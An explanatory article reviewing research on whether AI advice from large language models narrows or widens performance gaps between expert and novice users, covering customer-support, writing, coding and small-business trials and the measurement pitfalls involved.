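# Whether AI advice narrows or widens gaps between expert and novice users

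## How a gap between experts and novices is measured

AI advice is output from an artificial intelligence system that a person can accept, change or ignore before acting. Most of it now comes from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people use it for help with work, health and money. Researchers disagree on whether it narrows or widens the gap between users who know a great deal about a subject and those who know almost nothing, partly because they measure that gap differently.

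A company might give the same AI assistant to two customer-service agents, one in their second week and the other in their tenth year. The assistant suggests what the customer's problem is and drafts a reply. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied a tool of this kind at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The new agent may now send replies that they could not have written. The experienced agent may find the drafts no better than their own and lose time on them, or may quickly spot the bad drafts and use the good ones to serve far more customers. The tool alone does not determine which of these happens.

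When an AI system advises customer service agents, the agent still decides what to send. If the company let the system answer customers alone, it would have automated the work, and there would be no novices and experts left to compare. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that an experiment that gives workers a tool and measures their output cannot capture a firm's decision to cut the position. Such experiments also give everyone the same task, whereas in a real law firm the junior drafts memos and the partner looks after clients. A narrower gap on one task therefore may or may not carry over to jobs and pay.

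### Who counts as a novice

Researchers rarely observe directly how much people know about a task, so they separate experts from novices by years on the job, past performance, formal education or a test score. Ni and colleagues ranked Alibaba's agents by their customer ratings from the four weeks before the trial. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, divided 1,174 Argentine adults by schooling, with the cutoff at half of a postsecondary degree.

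These measures group people differently. In Argentina, the less educated group had worked for 10.3 years on average and the more educated group for 11.6, so sorting by experience would barely have separated them. At Alibaba, every agent in the trial had been in the job for less than a year, including those in the top fifth.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that the choice of measure can matter a good deal. They randomly assigned participants to study a technical subject with an LLM or with traditional resources. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained from the LLM. Skill at drawing out, filtering and verifying the AI's answers did, and participants low in that skill gained little or even lost. Anand and Idan would have seen no widening if they had sorted people by grades alone.

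### What a trial compares

In a randomized trial chance decides who gets the AI, so researchers can put a difference in outcome between the two groups down to it. The average difference does not reveal who gained. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a British economics course in which a tutor checked AI-generated study materials before students saw them. Access went with an average gain of 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the bottom fifth of the marks. (Theirs was a comparison of two year-groups of 85 students each, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.)

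Researchers call effects that differ between groups of people heterogeneous effects. The usual way to estimate them is to compare four groups at once. Cruces and colleagues used this equation:

Score = β₀ + β₁ × High + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (High × AI) + u

High is 1 for the more educated participants and 0 for the rest, AI is 1 for those randomly assigned the assistant, and u is everything else that affects a score. β₁ is the gap between the education groups without AI. β₂ is the assistant's effect on the less educated and β₂ + β₃ is its effect on the more educated, so β₃ is the change in the gap. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, calculated here from the less educated participants without AI. The gap without AI was 0.548 SD. The assistant raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 SD and those of the more educated by 0.834 SD, so β₃ was −0.408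 and the gap shrank to 0.139 SD.

β₃ is a difference between two differences, and chance blurs it more than it blurs an average effect. With four groups of equal size, its margin of error is twice as wide. A trial therefore needs about four times as many people to measure a change in the gap as precisely as it measures the average gain, and a small study that reports "no difference between groups" may simply have been unable to see one.

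A statistically significant gain among novices and a non-significant one among experts do not by themselves show that the gap narrowed. When Cruces and colleagues retested everyone without the assistant, the earlier help had produced a significant gain among the less educated (0.171 SD) and a non-significant one among the more educated (0.071 SD), but the difference between those gains was well within the range of chance.

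Researchers must also choose whether to measure the effect of having the AI or of using it. The lowest-rated fifth of Alibaba's agents used its suggestions in 39.3% of their chats, and the highest-rated fifth in 18.3%. Access lowered the top group's customer ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ni and colleagues estimated that going from no use to use in every chat would lower that group's ratings by 1.51 points. A manager deciding whether to turn on the tool needs the estimate for access, while the estimate for use is closer to the effect of the advice on an expert who takes it.

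### Absolute and relative gaps

The gap itself has two common definitions. The absolute gap is a subtraction, the expert group's average minus the novice group's. The relative gap is a ratio, the expert average divided by the novice average. Here are two invented trials, scored out of 100:

| | Novices | Experts | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, without AI | 40 | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
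| First trial, with AI | 60 | 95 | 35 | 1.6 |
| Second trial, without AI | 10 | 50 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Second trial, with AI | 15 | 60 | 45 | 4.0 |

In the first trial the gap narrows both as a ratio and as a difference. In the second it narrows as a ratio but widens as a difference, because the novices gained 50% on a very low base, while the experts gained only 20% but twice as many points. When both groups improve, a smaller difference always means a smaller ratio, but a smaller ratio can come with a larger difference. Reports that quote percentage gains therefore need careful reading. Lichtinger cites an experiment in which AI improved the work of weaker management consultants by about 43% and that of stronger ones by 17%. The difference between the groups also narrowed only if the weaker half had started with at least two-fifths of the stronger half's score. That is very likely among consultants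 at a single firm, but it would not be a safe assumption for patients or first-time investors.

The gap can't be expressed as a ratio if that would mean dividing by zero. Cruces and colleagues could report only an absolute gap because they set the less educated group's average without AI at zero. Whether the gap narrows can also depend on the outcome measured. With AI, their two groups converged on quality of work but not on speed. The more educated group finished about a quarter of a minute sooner without the assistant and 0.8 minutes sooner with it, though that difference could be due to chance.

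A gap can also narrow because the best performers get worse. Access to Alibaba's assistant raised the customer ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of agents by 0.81 points and lowered those of the highest-rated fifth by 0.28, so roughly a quarter of the narrowing came from the drop in the top group's ratings. The top group's customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem. The average rating across all agents rose a little, so a manager who looked only at the average and the gap would have missed the decline at the top.

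### Three ways a study can mislead

The first is a ceiling, the highest score that a test allows. Suppose an assistant raises everyone's score by 15 points. A novice goes from 50 to 65, but an expert who starts at 92 stops at 100, so the gap falls from 42 to 35 although both received the same help. The remedy is to use a task hard enough that few people reach the top, and to count those who do. In the Argentine trial, about 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated participants with AI scored in the top band. That is too few for the ceiling to explain the convergence, but because the more educated group reached the top band more often, a harder task might have left a gap somewhat larger than 0.139 SD.

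Regression to the mean is harder to spot. Any single score mixes skill with luck. If a firm calls the worst-rated fifth of its agents "novices" after one month, some of them are weak and others just had a run of angry customers. The unlucky ones recover the next month with or without AI, and some of the lucky ones at the top slip back. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), an analysis of a much-publicized classroom episode, accounts for both ceiling effects and regression to the mean in its statistical model, because even without AI, a ceiling squeezes high marks together and a lucky midterm tends to precede a lower final.

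In a before-and-after comparison, this drift looks like levelling. A randomized trial can remove it if researchers compare low-rated agents who have the assistant with low-rated agents who do not, as Ni and colleagues say they did. They also report that their results hold when they sort agents by other measures, such as speed of service, which is a useful check because a month of unlucky ratings does not affect an agent's measured speed. Even so, noisy sorting puts average agents in the novice group and makes any real difference between novices and experts look smaller than it is.

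One version of this problem occurs even in randomized experiments. To estimate how a treatment affects the people who would have done worst without it, researchers often use the control group to estimate how traits such as age and schooling relate to the outcome, then group everyone by predicted score. Abadie, Chingos and West (2018), in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, showed that this can produce substantial bias. Because each control participant's own outcome helps shape the formula, those who did badly by chance are more likely to be placed in the "low" group, which makes the treated people there look better by comparison. The bias therefore tends to make the treatment look most helpful for the weakest participants. Abadie and colleagues corrected it by predicting each person's score from other people's data, and demonstrated the correction on two American experiments,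 the National JTPA Study of job training and the Tennessee STAR trial of class sizes.

The third trap concerns who takes part. A company has already filtered its staff by hiring them and assigning them tasks, so its best and worst workers are more alike than two people picked at random. Cruces and colleagues ran their experiment outside firms for this reason. The filter is strong in the Alibaba trial, where the "top performers" were the best of a group who had been in the job for about 124 days on average, so their results may not apply to an agent with ten years' experience. Recruiting outside firms still leaves some filtering. Participants in Argentina needed a personal computer, which less educated people were less likely to have, and about a third of those eligible did not finish.

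### Older expectations and the present views

Two bodies of research that predate LLMs suggest that gaps would widen. The first, on skill-biased technical change, holds that new technology raises demand for skilled workers and replaces tasks that the unskilled used to do. Acemoglu (2002), in *Technical Change, Inequality, and the Labor Market*, described this as the consensus of the time, and noted that the wages of American college graduates relative to those of high-school graduates rose by over 25% between 1979 and 1995. Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998), in *Computing Inequality*, found strong and persistent growth in relative demand for college graduates from 1940 to 1996. However, *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* objects that wage inequality stabilized in the 1990s while computers kept improving. Technology has also favoured the less skilled at least once.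 Acemoglu pointed to nineteenth-century Britain, where factory machines harmed trained artisans by letting workers with few skills make what only the artisans had made before.

The second expectation comes from the study of mass media. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis, which holds that as more information flows into a society, better-off and better-educated people acquire it faster, so the gap in knowledge tends to grow. Less educated people may still learn something, but educated people learn more, partly because they read better and have more background knowledge. In American polls, the share of college-educated people who believed that humans would reach the moon rose from under 20% in 1949 to over 80% in 1965, while among those with only a grade-school education it reached 38%. Tichenor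 and colleagues wondered whether television might narrow the gap, since people watch it in much the same way whatever their schooling. Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, pooled studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found support for the hypothesis. Television kept gaps roughly the same, while print and especially online media appeared to widen them.

Research on AI advice has so far produced three views. The levelling view is that AI advice narrows gaps because it helps the least skilled most, by supplying what they lack. The expertise view is that it mainly benefits people who already know the subject, because they can ask better questions and catch wrong answers. The conditional view is that whether it narrows or widens gaps depends on the task, how good the AI is at it, and the mix of skills among its users.

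## The view that AI advice narrows gaps

For most of the history of computing, a programmer had to spell out every step a machine should take. This can be done for running a payroll but not for calming an angry customer, because the people who do that well cannot fully explain how they do it. Economists call such skill tacit knowledge. Computers took over the work that programmers could write down, and firms paid more for people who could do the rest. This is a large part of why economists came to expect new technology to widen gaps.

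The view that AI advice narrows gaps depends on LLMs learning from examples instead of written steps. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) argue in *Generative AI at Work* that a model trained on many people's work can learn what the best of them do differently and offer it to everyone. The weakest performers then get solutions they would not have thought of, while the best gain little because the model suggests what they already do.

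In 2024 the economist David Autor made the broader claim that AI could let people with limited formal training do work that used to require a long education. Cruces and colleagues connect this to what economists call task simplification, in which AI lowers the expertise a task demands, even though a person still does the task. This is not quite the same as passing on know-how. A support agent can learn a better way of questioning customers from the AI's suggestions, while someone who pastes in a finished report may hand in good work without learning anything. The gap narrows in both cases while the AI is available, but only the agent is likely to keep some of the benefit when it is not.

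The view has many current defenders. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, expects junior accountants to catch up with senior ones and average programmers to move closer to the best, but thinks owners of capital will gain the most.

### Learning from the best support agents

The study that did most to establish this view covers 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' technical questions by text chat. The software company they worked for introduced an assistant built on an early GPT model over the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT. The assistant's developer had trained it further on past chats, labeled by whether they had solved the customer's problem and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. The assistant suggested replies and linked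 to technical documents, but offered nothing when it had too little data on a problem.

Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15%, from a base of about two. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on speed, success at solving problems and customer satisfaction. The lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the top fifth resolved no more than before and their success rate and customer ratings fell slightly. Newer agents also gained more than experienced ones. Those in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems an hour, and those with more than a year's experience saw no change.

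Managers decided who got the assistant and when, rather than assigning it at random, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output with the change over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. This leaves some doubt, since the agents who eventually got access had been resolving more problems than those who never did (2.0 an hour against 1.7). But the results held when the researchers used the date an agent's team began to get access, which a manager's opinion of one agent is less likely to affect. A randomized pilot also gave similar estimates, though it had only 22 identifiable agents with the tool.

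New agents with the assistant took two months to reach 2.5 resolved problems an hour, while agents who never had it took eight to ten months.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the assistant passed know-how from the best agents to the others by scoring how similar the agents' messages were in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the assistant, the messages of high-skill and low-skill agents had a similarity of 0.55. With it, this rose to 0.61, and the low-skill agents' writing changed more. One agent's messages from different months have a similarity of about 0.67, so the two groups moved roughly halfway to writing like the same person. This fits the theory that the assistant spreads know-how, but it would also happen if everyone clicked on the same suggestions and learned nothing.

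Software outages provide a better test of whether agents learned from the AI assistant. When it went down, agents who had used it for only a month handled chats about as fast as they had before they got it. Agents who had used it for three months stayed faster than before, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare and not random, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that some agents had learned from the suggestions.

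The gains also varied with the problem. The assistant cut chat times by about 15% on the topics an agent had met least often and by 10% on those the agent knew best. Advice on password resets helps little because even a new agent can do them. The reduction was smaller on the topics that were rarest across the whole company than on moderately rare ones, probably because the model's training data also had few examples of them.

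This levelling depends on the top agents, whose chats trained the model but who gain nothing from it. Over time they followed its suggestions more often, even though the quality of their work fell slightly. If they stop writing original answers, later versions of the model will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign yet that the model was getting worse, but they ask whether firms should pay workers for the data they supply.

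### Writing and coding

The early experiment on professional writing was randomized, but it provides less evidence about know-how. In early 2023 Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

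ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised average quality by 18%. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while people with high grades kept their grades. Both saved about ten minutes. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference, because it affects people both with and without ChatGPT.

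The way participants used ChatGPT makes this weaker evidence of novices catching up. A third said they had submitted its text unedited. Just over half said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and more time spent on editing did not bring higher grades. Users scored no better than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers slipped in for grading. Grades on the second task therefore mostly reflected ChatGPT's writing, rather than the participants' own as in the first task, so the gap between participants would naturally shrink.

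The evidence on software developers is less firm. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The companies gave a random subset early access to GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 worked mainly by completing code as a developer typed. Developers who used it finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Newer and more junior developers adopted it more and gained more, but Cui and colleagues call this finding suggestive because only Microsoft supplied data on length of service and rank.

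These tools are now old. Later research on coding has been mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of more than 160,000 developers in which the productivity gains went mainly to experienced ones. The support assistant and GPT-3.5 now have far more capable successors, and two later experiments, in China and Argentina, allow a better test of the levelling view.

### People with less schooling

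Studies within a firm or occupation can show that a weak copywriter catches up with a strong one, but Autor's claim is about people who never had the training. A British experiment on a representative sample of working-age adults might have tested that claim. However, Cruces and colleagues point out that participants with more schooling did no better even without AI, so there was no education gap to narrow.

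Cruces and colleagues therefore designed a task on which schooling would matter. Between September and November 2025, their 1,174 Argentine participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food-delivery service or an appliance store, with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They answered three questions about what had gone wrong and proposed a solution, and good work could earn them up to about $18 in gift cards. A random half had a chat window with GPT-4.1, which already had the report loaded. Another model graded every answer ten times against a fixed scheme, with two-thirds of the marks for content and one-third for writing. Two economics students also graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used AI, and the correlation between their marks and the model's was above 0.9.

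The assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between the education groups, and less educated participants with AI did far better than more educated participants without it (1.242 SD against 0.548 SD). AI improved more than the writing. The share of participants who found the root cause of the business problem rose from about 50% to 84% among the less educated and from 65% to 88% among the more educated.

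If anything, the trial understates the assistant's effect. Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about one in six of those offered the assistant didn't use it.

The remaining gap appears to reflect differences in how the two groups used the assistant. Both used it about equally heavily, averaging almost three messages each and asking for help on about 61% of the parts of the task. But more educated participants gave the assistant more detailed guidance on how to reason through the problem. They were also 6.7 percentage points more likely to begin with a highly specific message and 7.5 points more likely to work through the conversation in an organized way. Less educated participants were 10 points more likely to paste the AI's text in whole, while the more educated more often paraphrased it or mixed it with their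 own writing.

This account is plausible, but Cruces and colleagues did not assign people to write better prompts, so people who write specific prompts may be better at the task anyway. The remaining gap of 0.139 SD is also uncertain. Its margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.31 SD, so there may be little or no gap for the chat logs to explain.

### Taking the assistant away

Right after the task, all participants explained the root cause in their own words, as if their boss had asked in person, and answered two multiple-choice questions, all without the assistant. More educated participants scored 0.300 SD higher than less educated ones among those who had never had the assistant, and 0.200 SD higher among those who had just used it.

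The less educated kept a modest benefit of 0.171 SD, so the assistant had not made them worse at explaining the problem, which other experiments suggest can happen. But the gap may not have narrowed. Less educated people who had used AI still scored slightly lower than more educated people who had not, though that difference could be due to chance. On the main task, the less educated with AI had scored far higher than the more educated without it.

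How much people retained depended on how they used the AI. Cruces and colleagues split the AI group by how much of the task participants asked the assistant to solve and how long they spent on it. Among those who asked for a lot of help, the slower and faster groups did about equally well on the main task (1.88 and 1.97 SD). On the follow-up, the slower group scored 0.73 SD and the faster group scored 0.07. Participants chose how long to spend, so some of this difference may reflect motivation. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, schooling, work experience and other traits.

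The follow-up came minutes later and was about the same business problem. It tested whether people understood the answer they had submitted, which is much easier than solving a new problem alone. So the experiment is strong evidence that AI narrows the gap in what people can produce with it, but only weak evidence that it narrows the gap in what they can do without it.

### When the best performers get worse

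Both education groups in Argentina did better with AI, but the top performers at Alibaba did worse. Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job who handled refunds, returns and shipping fees on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. A randomly chosen 2,895 of them spent four weeks in early 2024 with an AI tool that showed two lines at the start of a chat, a diagnosis and a proposed solution, which they could send with one click, edit or ignore.

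On average the assistant did modest good. Agents identified the problem 7.9% faster, chats were 1.1% shorter, and customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem did not change. Ni and colleagues then divided agents into fifths by their earlier ratings:

| Agents, by earlier rating | Chats in which they used the AI's text | Effect of access on rating (points) | Effect of access on repeat contacts (percentage points) |
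|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | 0.0 |
| Second | 25.3% | +0.19 | −0.1 |
| Middle | 21.9% | +0.08 | −0.2 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.02 | −0.3 |
| Top fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | +0.9 |

The effects on ratings in the fourth quintile, and on repeat contacts in every quintile except the top one, were too small to distinguish from chance.

Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the way the top agents worked. Taobao's agents handle two or three chats at once. Among the top fifth, going from never using the assistant to using it in every chat increased the time spent away from a given chat by an estimated 27%, though that figure is fairly uncertain, and slowed replies by an estimated 9%. The delays came in the later stages of the chat, after the AI's part was over. The extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes of the chat, so it seems more likely that customers felt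 neglected than that they had received a bad solution.

They also checked four other explanations:

- The top agents might have got worse suggestions. But the AI's diagnosis matched the category that the agent finally recorded about as often for them as for the lowest fifth.
- They might have trusted the AI too much. They used it less than half as often.
- They might have spent too long weighing each suggestion. They took 6.4 seconds on average, against 7.7 for the lowest fifth.
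- They might have had more chats to handle. They had no more than comparable agents without the assistant.

That makes disruption the best available explanation, though Ni and colleagues do not consider it proven. It also leaves something unexplained. About half of the top agents' switches took them to the opening of another chat, where the assistant could help, but the same was true of the other groups, and the assistant did not lengthen their time away. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw a slight decline among the best agents in their own study, and suggested that the advice distracts strong performers or leads them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

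Whether the Alibaba result counts as a success depends on the company's goals. Customers of the weakest agents were much happier, but their problems were no more likely to stay solved, probably because the assistant could not change what company rules allowed agents to offer. Customers of the best agents were less happy, and their problems were less likely to stay solved. Alibaba gave the assistant to every agent the day after the trial ended.

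If Alibaba had given the tool only to the lowest fifth of agents, these estimates imply that the ratings gap between the top and bottom fifths would have narrowed by 0.81 points instead of 1.10, and that no agent's service would have got worse. That outcome seems clearly better, though it would count as worse if the tool were judged by the size of the gap. Ni and colleagues sensibly recommend fitting the rollout to agents' skill and showing top agents how their results have changed, but a company would have to identify its top agents from a noisy month or so of ratings.

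### Bounded tasks and reliable AI

These results may not apply widely, because most of the tasks were short and well defined, and the AI was good at them. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that the writing in their experiment was fairly generic, needed neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company, and could be described to ChatGPT in a short prompt. When they surveyed participants two weeks later, about a third of those who were not using ChatGPT at work said that it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. In Argentina, the assistant already had the report, so participants did not have to work out what information to give it. At Alibaba, five kinds of request made up 97% of the cases, and company procedures laid out how to handle them.

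Under these conditions a novice hardly needs the skills that the expertise view emphasizes, eliciting good answers and verifying them. In the Alibaba data, the lowest-rated agents used the AI's text in 40.4% of the chats in which its diagnosis matched the category they finally recorded, and in 37.0% of those in which it did not. For the top agents the figures were 19.7% and 15.5%. The measure is crude because it infers the AI's diagnosis from keywords, but neither group seems to have filtered out wrong diagnoses very effectively. The lowest-rated agents' ratings rose anyway, which can happen when most suggestions are good or when mistakes are easy to correct. Using AI advice with so little checking would be risky for someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

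Results look different where these conditions fail. In the experiment on management consultants, AI access worsened performance on a task beyond the AI's abilities. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser, the stronger businesses did better and the weaker ones did worse.

Defenders of the levelling view can reasonably reply that much paid work is bounded in this way, and that the studies of support agents took place in real jobs, with real customers, over weeks or months. AI has also become much more reliable since 2023, so novices can safely use it for more tasks.

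But better AI won't necessarily narrow the gap further. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that the gains depend on how the AI's ability compares with the user's. An assistant that is better than a novice and about as good as an expert will help the novice more. One that is better than both could help both, and might help the expert more. Cruces and colleagues similarly say that more capable models could shrink or reverse the advantage their less educated participants gained from GPT-4.1, which was good at what those participants found hardest, organizing information and writing fluent prose.

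## The view that AI advice favours people who already know the subject

The expertise view is mainly about open-ended problems, where no company procedure sets out the right answer and the AI has only the information the user types. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports an experiment on such problems in Kenya. One user, who had a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus, asked an AI adviser how to get ahead of several competitors close by. It suggested unusual dishes, better service, a loyalty scheme, community events and a cleaner kitchen. When the owner asked for more on the loyalty scheme, it gave five further ideas, including punch cards and birthday treats. These ideas sound sensible, but punch cards are profitable only if the same customers come back, and the AI had no information on whether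 the place relied on regulars or on passengers passing through once.

To benefit from advice like this, the owner has to describe the problem well, choose among the suggestions, notice the bad ones and recover when a choice goes wrong. Knowing the trade helps with all four. Economists would call that knowledge a complement to the AI, meaning each is worth more to someone who has the other. David Holtz, a researcher on the Kenyan experiment, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access."

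Identical advice can help one person and harm another. Suppose an adviser offers ten ideas, of which six would raise a shop's profit by 5% and four would cut it by 10%. An owner who can't tell them apart and picks one at random loses 1% on average (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10), while an owner who recognizes the bad ideas gains 5%. If only one idea in twenty were bad, the first owner would gain 4.25% on average and the second would still gain 5%, so the gap would almost disappear. AI advice could therefore favour experts even if novices asked equally good questions, as long as a fair amount of the advice was bad and novices were worse at spotting it.

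In the studies that favour the levelling view, someone had usually done much of this sorting in advance, for instance by training the assistant on the best agents' chats. Dang and Nguyen point out that in the studies where AI widened gaps or did harm, the users themselves decided which advice to accept and how far to rely on the AI.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

Otis and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for about a year, often selling food, clothes or farm produce. Monthly profits averaged about 19,500 shillings, or roughly $120.

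The researchers randomly assigned 322 of the owners to an AI adviser on the messaging app WhatsApp. They built it on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and instructed it to answer each question with three to five cheap, practical strategies. The other 318 owners got a business guide from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Few people read such guides, so it served as a kind of placebo. Both groups knew they had been given something meant to help, which makes it less likely that the AI group reported better results just to please the researchers.

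The researchers also warned users that the adviser might be wrong, told them to think carefully before acting on its advice, and showed them how to ask questions. For example, a sugarcane farmer should mention having a two-acre plot, a drought and little cash, rather than just asking "How can I make more money?"

The owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the trial and four afterwards, the last in early November 2023. Otis and colleagues combined these figures into one index and split the owners at the midpoint of their results before the trial.

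On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But owners who had started in the bottom half did nearly 10% worse than similar owners without it, and those in the top half may have done over 15% better. The gap between the two groups therefore widened, both as a difference and as a ratio.

The losses are better established than the gains. If the adviser had no effect on the weaker businesses, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. For the stronger businesses the figure is about 7%, because a few very successful firms make the top half's results noisy. If the adviser affected both groups equally, a gap between the two effects as large as the one found, a little over 0.20 SD, would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Otis and colleagues said in advance that they would divide owners by past performance, so they did not try many groupings and pick one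 that gave a striking result.

The findings are weaker when the researchers analyse the data on a scale close to percentages. They argue that this scale is misleading here because it gives enormous weight to owners who report no revenue, and say they wanted to know how the gap changed in shillings. That is a fair defence, but the result still depends partly on whether the gap is measured in absolute or relative terms.

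Past performance was also an imperfect predictor of who gained. In a 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues used machine learning to rank business owners by how much they were likely to benefit. In the half likely to benefit more, about two-thirds had been high performers, compared with about a third in the other half. A sizable minority of weaker owners probably benefited from the adviser, and some stronger ones did badly.

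### Same advice, different choices

Both groups used the adviser in much the same way. Among owners who had it, 90% of low performers and 86% of high performers asked it something. Low performers sent slightly more messages, 18.7 on average against 15.5 for high performers. Their questions were about equally long, and the median owner in each group received 15 pieces of advice.

High and low performers differed in what they did next. In the follow-up surveys, owners described changes they had made to their businesses. Access to the adviser made low performers about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising, from a base of 41%, but had no clear effect on how often high performers mentioned them. High performers became about 10 points more likely to credit the AI without being asked. They also used about a fifth more unusual words, such as "detergent" or "headphones",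 which suggests changes specific to their trade. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes some of these changes. A cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

Otis and colleagues now argue that low performers chose generic advice that cost them money, while high performers picked out the ideas that suited them. In a February 2024 draft, they wrote instead that low performers did worse because they had asked for help with harder business problems. The estimates of who gained and lost hardly changed between versions, but the researchers' reading of the chat logs did.

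By the later draft, the researchers had looked for differences between the questions of high and low performers and found none. GPT-4 sorted the questions into ten topics, and both groups asked about much the same things, most often ideas for new businesses. The researchers also trained a program to guess from an owner's questions which group the owner belonged to. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and did no better with the adviser's answers. If the questions and the advice were alike, the difference in results had to come from what people did with the advice.

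This is stronger evidence against the first explanation than for the second. The margin of error on the guessing test runs from 42% to 58%, so the test could have missed a modest difference in the questions. The researchers also came up with both explanations after seeing the results. They had planned seven other measures in advance, which covered areas such as management practices, innovation and use of time, and none showed a consistent pattern.

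The evidence on discounts is also less damning than it looks. Among owners without the adviser, 55% of high performers mentioned discounts or advertising, against 41% of low performers. The AI raised the low performers' rate to roughly that of high performers without it. Discounts and advertising are unlikely to be bad ideas in general if more successful owners mention them more often. Otis and colleagues say only that such moves hurt when they don't suit the business, and they did not measure whether each owner's discounts helped.

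Access to cash may also explain the different choices. High performers with the adviser reported adding a salon, stocking gas cylinders and selling broiler chickens, all of which take money to start, while a discount needs no investment. An owner with little cash might see that selling gas cylinders is the better idea and still cut prices, because that is what they can afford. Past profits depend on cash, location and luck as well as knowledge, and the experiment can't separate them. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether better choices can be taught or whether the losses reflect deeper differences between owners.

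Despite these doubts, the Kenyan trial is the best evidence for the expertise view. It was randomized, followed real businesses for two months, and found harm among the people AI advice was supposed to help most. If poor judgment did cause the losses, a warning that the advice might be wrong was not enough to prevent them.

### Debaters and programmers

In *When GenAI increases inequality* (2024), Toni Roldán reports a randomized trial in a university debating competition in Spain. Students used AI to prepare for one-on-one debates, and those with higher ability gained significantly more from it than the others. The 142 students all studied law, economics or business, according to *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where part of the trial took place.

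Debating differs from the writing tasks in which novices caught up. A student can submit a press release written by ChatGPT even if they don't understand it, but a debater has to answer an opponent's unpredictable arguments. The AI can supply facts and arguments beforehand, but the student still has to remember them, see which ones apply and express them well. Roldán's preregistered plan, *The impact of ChatGPT on policy debates* (2023), included a short training session for the AI group as well as access to ChatGPT. Stronger students may have learned more from the training, so the trial can't show that access alone would have widened the gap.

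Some accounts also cite a 2024 paper on AI in materials research that reported large gains for top scientists, but MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) studied more than 160,000 developers in *Who is using AI to code?*, the analysis that Cruces and colleagues cite. They trained a program to recognize AI-written functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) in the programming language Python, and ran it on over 30 million contributions to GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this raised developers' quarterly output by 3.6%. Experienced developers produced more and moved into new kinds of software more readily, while early-career developers showed no significant benefit.

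Beginners used AI the most, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, so low use can't explain their small gains. An experienced developer can often tell at a glance that a suggested function will fail on an empty file, while a beginner may find out only after an hour spent on the error. That difference would explain the small gains, though Daniotti and colleagues did not observe people checking code.

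Daniotti and colleagues' result conflicts with the company trials that Cui and colleagues pooled, in which junior developers seemed to gain more. Neither result settles the question. Cui and colleagues assigned access at random, but their evidence on juniors comes from one company and is imprecise. Daniotti and colleagues studied far more developers, but the developers chose whether to use AI, and those who took it up may have been about to become more productive anyway. Counting contributions would also miss any gains beginners made by writing better code rather than more of it, or by finishing a course sooner.

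### Coding background and subject knowledge

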